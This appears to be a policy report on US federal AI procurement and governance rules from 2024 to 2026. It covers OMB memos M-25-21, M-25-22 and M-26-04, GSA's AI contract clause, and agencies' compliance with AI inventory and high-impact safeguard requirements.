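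M-24-18 said contracts for biometric systems should address whether the vendor had collected its training data lawfully and whether the system worked accurately across different groups. Vendors of facial recognition were to submit their systems to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for evaluation where practicable. M-25-22 replaced the specific provisions on biometrics and generative AI with a promise that OMB would write "playbooks" on both. Law enforcement's use of facial recognition remains on M-25-21's list of presumed high-impact uses, so the minimum practices can still apply to it.

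M-24-18 had a weak environmental provision. It said agencies buying general-purpose generative AI "should consider" its environmental impact and could ask vendors about energy, water and carbon emissions. M-25-22 does not address environmental impact.

M-25-22 dropped two other requirements because the rules on using AI changed. Vendors no longer have to help agencies notify people about adverse AI decisions, because M-25-21 doesn't require that notice. M-25-22 also dropped M-24-18's requirement that contracts, where appropriate, give agencies the results of tests for algorithmic discrimination.

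### "Unbiased AI" and M-26-04

Eight months after M-25-22, OMB added a different kind of bias requirement. M-26-04, issued on December 11, 2025, carries out Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

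Agencies immediately had to include terms on these principles in new solicitations. They should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before exercising an option to extend. By March 11, 2026, agencies also had to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report outputs that violated the principles. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its contracting staff in May. M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it.

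At a minimum, agencies must ask an LLM vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, instructions for users and a way to send feedback. For some uses, an agency may also ask about the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers, its content filters, any training done abroad and the results of bias tests, such as one that compares the model's answers to pairs of political questions. OMB told agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

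Some of the documentation requirements that Vought dropped in April 2025 came back in December for a different purpose. Agencies now have a specific reason to ask whether a chatbot favors one political party, but M-25-22 doesn't specifically tell them to ask whether benefits software makes more mistakes about one racial group.

Agencies often buy LLMs through resellers, who may know little about how the developer trained the model. OMB acknowledged that what an agency can learn in these cases depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract for default, and OMB advised agencies to write contracts that support this.

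### The General Services Administration's guide and contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. Vought gave it 100 days, until July 12, 2025, to plan one or more public guides to buying AI, but set no deadline for publishing them. He gave it 200 days, until October 20, to build an online library of sample clauses and negotiated prices, open only to executive agencies. In December, OMB was still promising to share GSA's sample transparency terms "when available".

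GSA's contract clause has more force than a guide because it binds vendors directly. GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, 2026, according to Letson, Fuentes and colleagues in *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (2026). The draft turned the preference for American AI into a ban on foreign systems, including any component that a non-US entity had made or controlled. It also required vendors to let the government use their AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the AI from refusing requests because of the vendor's policies.

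The draft came soon after a dispute between the Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the department had reportedly insisted on using Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", and the government then ordered all agencies to stop using the company's technology.

The first draft of the clause drew objections. The Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, warned in its comments, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that the clause would undermine the administration's own AI goals.

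GSA published a revised draft in June. It limited the clause to LLMs and dropped the broad license, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But the obligations still applied to developers and service providers that had no contract with the government, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026).

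The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower license and a more risk-based approach to foreign ownership. It still wanted a phased start and workable terms for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to remove the foreign restrictions on open-source components. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also raised major concerns.

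GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a "class deviation", a departure from its purchasing regulations that it can put into effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to include it in new contracts from October 19, 2026. They may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in its main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, is still to come.

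The clause covers chatbots, AI agents and office software in which an LLM is a "material feature", if government data goes into or comes out of the LLM. It may therefore cover some word processors that M-25-22 does not. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service and requires vendors to report material violations of it within 72 hours. This restores a reporting deadline, but not M-24-18's general duty to report serious AI incidents.

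A GSA spokesperson said that the agency was "thoughtfully integrating stakeholder feedback" to reduce duplicated work and make the clause more commercially workable. The changes described in Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, support much of that reply:

- Subcontractors have obligations only if they handle government data, as Nvidia had urged.
- Prime contractors don't have to pass foreign-control requirements down to fully open models, which publish their code and training data as well as their weights.
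- If the government ends an order because of a violation, the vendor's liability for shutting down the system stops at 25% of the order's value.

Open-weight models did not get the same exception from the foreign-control requirements. The government also gained a broader right to suspend an LLM "at any time", whereas the June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem.

GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on building in partisan judgments. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reported that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the change and called the earlier requirement technically and contractually unworkable. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne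 McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject vendors over content they had decided was ideological.

The final clause alone may not satisfy M-26-04, which still requires contract terms on both principles. The clause lets agencies request documents and testing methods related to the principles, but it no longer explicitly requires neutrality. A cautious agency may add its own neutrality term to an order, and vendors would then face varying requirements that a standard clause could have prevented.

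## Who oversees the rules, and have agencies followed them?

Under M-25-21, agencies largely oversee their own compliance. Each one decides which of its AI uses are high-impact, documents its own safeguards and publishes its own list of uses. Most of the oversight positions, committees and reports date from M-24-10, but Vought changed some of the job requirements and deadlines.

### Officers, boards and reports

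| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer | Senior executive in CFO Act agencies; at least grade GS-15 elsewhere | Senior executive in CFO Act agencies; at least GS-14 elsewhere |
| Governance board (CFO Act agencies) | Convene within 60 days; meet at least twice a year | Convene within 90 days; no minimum number of meetings |
| Interagency council | Led by OMB under Executive Order 14110 | Led by OMB; ends in April 2030 unless OMB's director extends it |
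| Public AI strategy (CFO Act agencies) | Due in 365 days | Due in 180 days |
| Compliance plan | Due in 180 days, then every two years until 2036 | Same |
| Generative AI | Look for useful applications and set safeguards; no deadline | Write a policy within 270 days |
| Inventory | Yearly, plus totals for uses that agencies can't list one by one | Yearly |

GS-15 is the top grade of the government's main pay scale, so a small agency can now give the job of Chief AI Officer to someone one step less senior. The officer's list of duties also shrank from 21 items to ten. Vought removed the duties to promote equity and inclusion in AI governance and to prioritize uses that advance "equitable outcomes", and added support for tracking AI spending.

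M-24-10 let an agency name its chief information officer as Chief AI Officer, but in CFO Act agencies managing AI had to be a primary role for that person. Vought's M-25-21 still lets chief information officers hold the post but drops that requirement. In 2025 the chief information officers of Homeland Security and of Housing and Urban Development also served as Chief AI Officers, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*. Someone with both jobs may have to decide whether to waive a safeguard for a system that their own office runs.

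A deputy secretary or equivalent still chairs each governance board, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. Officials responsible for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties must still take part, but the list no longer includes "equity" officials. Staff from human resources, purchasing, customer experience and the programs that use the AI now need seats only "when relevant". Vought also cut the advice that agencies consider including the inspector general's office, an agency's internal watchdog.

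M-25-21 also moves decisions down the hierarchy. Agencies must let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risks of an AI use, and Vought encouraged agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the program's results. The manager of a claims office probably understands a claims tool better than a deputy secretary does, but the manager who now accepts the tool's risks also has the most to gain from a faster office.

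Agencies' AI strategies under M-24-10 were due on March 28, 2025, six days before Vought rescinded the memo. They had to explain how the agency would judge AI against its equity goals and civil rights commitments. Strategies under M-25-21 must instead explain to the public how the agency's spending on AI benefits Americans. The body of M-25-21 says only that agencies "should develop a policy" on generative AI, but the table of actions at the end lists the policy among the tasks for every agency, due by December 29, 2025.

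Greg Barbaccia chairs the interagency CAIO Council, according to its *Leadership & Members* page. MeriTalk reported that he became federal chief AI officer in 2025 while remaining federal chief information officer.

In May 2025, Brookings called the continuity between the two administrations' memos "more striking than the change". At least 57 agencies had appointed Chief AI Officers by July 2024, and Vought kept those posts along with the boards, the council and the inventories, so agencies could keep using the staff and procedures they had already paid for. Brookings counted the publication of waivers as a new requirement, but M-24-10 already required it, so the continuity is slightly greater than Brookings thought. Still, a board with the same chair and most of the same members could approve tools it would have rejected in 2024, so what agencies have done with the structure is better evidence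 of continuity than the structure itself.

### How OMB enforces the rules

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the minimum practices for each high-impact use or stop using the AI. OMB can see the records through the yearly inventory, periodic reviews or requests to the agency. M-25-21 does not require anyone outside the agency to certify the work, and it sets no penalty for an agency that leaves a non-compliant system running.

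M-24-10 also required Chief AI Officers to set up controls with legal, purchasing and security staff to keep non-compliant AI out of use. M-25-21 gives them the more general task of overseeing compliance.

The public relies mainly on agencies' AI inventories to judge whether they've followed the rules. If an agency leaves the testing field blank, readers can't tell whether the agency skipped the test or just didn't report it.

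### Late plans and strategies

Compliance plans and strategies were due on September 30, 2025. FedScoop found about 20 plans and 14 strategies from 22 agencies. It found neither document for nine of the CFO Act agencies. That is a low number of plans, because every agency that used AI had to produce one.

NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown when FedScoop asked about the missing documents. The shutdown began on October 1, the day after the documents were due, so it could explain a long delay but not the missed deadline. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) released its strategy in early December, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

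The plans that agencies did publish varied a lot. The Transportation Department described a committee that reviews AI for effects on safety, rights and security, and a database that tracks each determination and waiver. The Securities and Exchange Commission said it planned to develop a waiver process. The Energy Department repeated its 2024 complaints about data and computing infrastructure in almost the same words. No agency reported approving a waiver.

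### What the inventories show

Agencies reported roughly 700 uses of AI in 2023 and 2,133 in 2024, according to FedScoop. The 2025 total was 3,611, an increase of 69%. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gave the increase as 105% because it used a 2024 figure of 1,757, which was probably an early count that left out agencies that reported late.

Part of the growth in disclosed AI uses comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started listing research projects it previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The rest of the government still added about 1,000 uses.

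These totals don't support the White House's complaint that the old rules held back adoption. Reported uses tripled between 2023 and 2024, the year M-24-10 took effect, and then grew more slowly under M-25-21. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Better reporting inflates all of these growth rates, and adoption might have been even faster without M-24-10.

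The inventories also omit the exempt defense and intelligence agencies and any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting unit. For 2025, OMB had agencies report some widely used commercial AI separately from the inventories. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of CFO Act agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

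Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compared the share of AI uses that agencies singled out for safeguards in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, agencies labeled 351 uses (16.5% of the total) rights-impacting or safety-impacting. In 2025, they labeled 445 uses (12.3%) high-impact. NASA's research projects explain some of the drop in share, but without NASA the 2025 share would still be about 14%.

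The Brookings researchers matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name across the two years to find out whether agencies had relabeled the same tools. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 (85%) were still high-impact in 2025. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and upgraded eight others. The downgraded tools included software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI's output did not meet the "principal basis" test.

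Agencies across the government put 110 AI uses in a new category for those they had presumed high-impact but then determined were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who studied the inventory, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test was "extremely narrow". Friedler, who worked on M-24-10, said the test could confuse some officials and serve as a loophole for others. She thought it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be easier, but it would also cover many minor tools, as trade groups feared when OMB published its 2023 draft.

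According to Brookings, more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in agencies' AI inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies had to publish the inventories by January 28, 2026, a deadline the administration had pushed back from December 2 because of the government shutdown. The safeguards themselves weren't due until two months later, so the 85% figure measures poor disclosure early in the year, not the final rate of non-compliance.

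### The deadline of April 3, 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and checked the answers against updated inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, but listed the monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
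| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
| Energy | Relabeled two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Had not posted an updated inventory |

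The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had the most work to do because it has most of the government's high-impact uses. It filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include AI that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. But Friedler was disappointed with the VA's entries in the consolidated inventory that OMB published later that month. They gave less detail than in 2024 about how the department protects veterans, though she acknowledged that it might be taking the same care without publishing it.

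An agency may have a legitimate reason to relabel a tool. There is a good case that a general office assistant like Copilot falls outside the definition, and Energy may have been too cautious the first time. But agencies that were not ready in 2026 had more incentive to relabel tools than in 2024, because they had fewer legitimate alternatives. In 2024, OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses, according to *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, an article by the AI auditing firm BABL AI. M-25-21 offers no extensions.

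Agencies rarely used the waiver process. The one active waiver that FedScoop described exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The Energy Department had labeled the tool not high-impact, and a tool that is not high-impact does not need a waiver.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology had little sympathy for agencies that were still struggling. He pointed out that M-25-21 kept many of the practices in M-24-10, so agencies had been working on them since March 2024.

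### Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted its updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. A partial shutdown had been limiting the department's operations for more than 50 days when FedScoop reported on the missed deadline. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept the shutdown as an excuse, because the department had known the deadline for a year.

DHS has more than 50 high-impact uses in various stages, and the update generally filled in the missing information about safeguards. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that several entries had become less informative. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers, gave no reason and deleted the safeguard information it had published. The department appears to have broken the rule that agencies publish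 a justification for each determination, unless it posted one elsewhere.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a tool that captures and analyzes license plates back to the pilot stage, although the inventory listed it as operating since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress". The pilot exemption could apply if ICE cut the tool back to a limited trial and the Chief AI Officer certified it, but changing the label alone would not be enough. ICE did not explain the change.

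Another ICE entry covered translation software for immigration interviews. The January inventory listed the software as not yet deployed, but the July version gave a deployment date of June 2025. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology praised the new entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the steps to reduce them, but objected that the public had waited a year to learn that the tool was in use.

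ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One, "Hurricane Score", had rated noncitizens since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending, on a scale of one to five. The other was an AI résumé screener that ICE had launched only in January. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment, and Wirtschafter guessed that the score had not helped as intended. If the new requirements prompted either retirement, it would be a good example of the rules removing a risky system from use.

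### Health and Human Services

HHS listed nearly 450 uses in its 2025 inventory, the most of any agency, and labeled two of them high-impact. DHS labeled 23% of its uses high-impact, the Justice Department 36% and the VA 59%, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. HHS had flagged only four uses in 2024, and none of those was on its 2025 high-impact list. It also determined that 13 uses it had presumed high-impact did not meet the definition.

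One of the downgraded tools, built with the software company Palantir, extracts facts from government notices about children separated from their parents. HHS reasoned that the tool only extracts data and checks that the data is complete. That is a plausible reading of "principal basis" if staff consult the original notices before they act.

A second tool processes reports about the safety of children whom the department has released from its care. In 2024, HHS wrote that the AI would recommend which reports to handle first. A similar entry in 2025, under a new title, doesn't mention priorities. If HHS removed that function, the downgrade makes sense. But if the software still recommends which reports to handle first, its output could be the main reason a child in danger gets help late.

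HHS also planned to have AI make "the first cut at scoring" essays for nursing and health service scholarships. The department had flagged this use in 2024 but did not list it as presumed high-impact in 2025. Vought had dropped education from the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, though access to education is still part of the definition of high-impact AI. The tool was not yet in use, so HHS had not missed a deadline. HHS did not answer FedScoop's repeated questions about how it classified its AI.

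Anex-Ries asked whether HHS was reading the definition faithfully or opportunistically. The published reasons, which he said were two sentences long, are too short to answer that question. An agency could show good faith by publishing the full analysis behind each determination, with sensitive details removed.

### Are the memos still in force?

As far as public reporting shows, OMB had not replaced either memo by early December 2026, though M-26-04 had added to M-25-22. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management still based its hiring advice on M-25-21 and reminded agencies that a high-impact label is "not a prohibition on adoption", FedScoop reported.

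The September 2026 order on the term "Super Intelligence" has so far changed vocabulary more than duties. In October the State Department told its staff to use the new term in emails, speeches, websites and official titles but not to change legal language, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). The department's Chief AI Officer may therefore get a new title while keeping the responsibilities set out in M-25-21.

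The AI in Government Act requires OMB to update its guidance every two years, so the next update is due in April 2027 if the count runs from M-25-21. Agencies would have 180 days after any update to publish new compliance plans. Without an update, their next plans are due in the fall of 2027.
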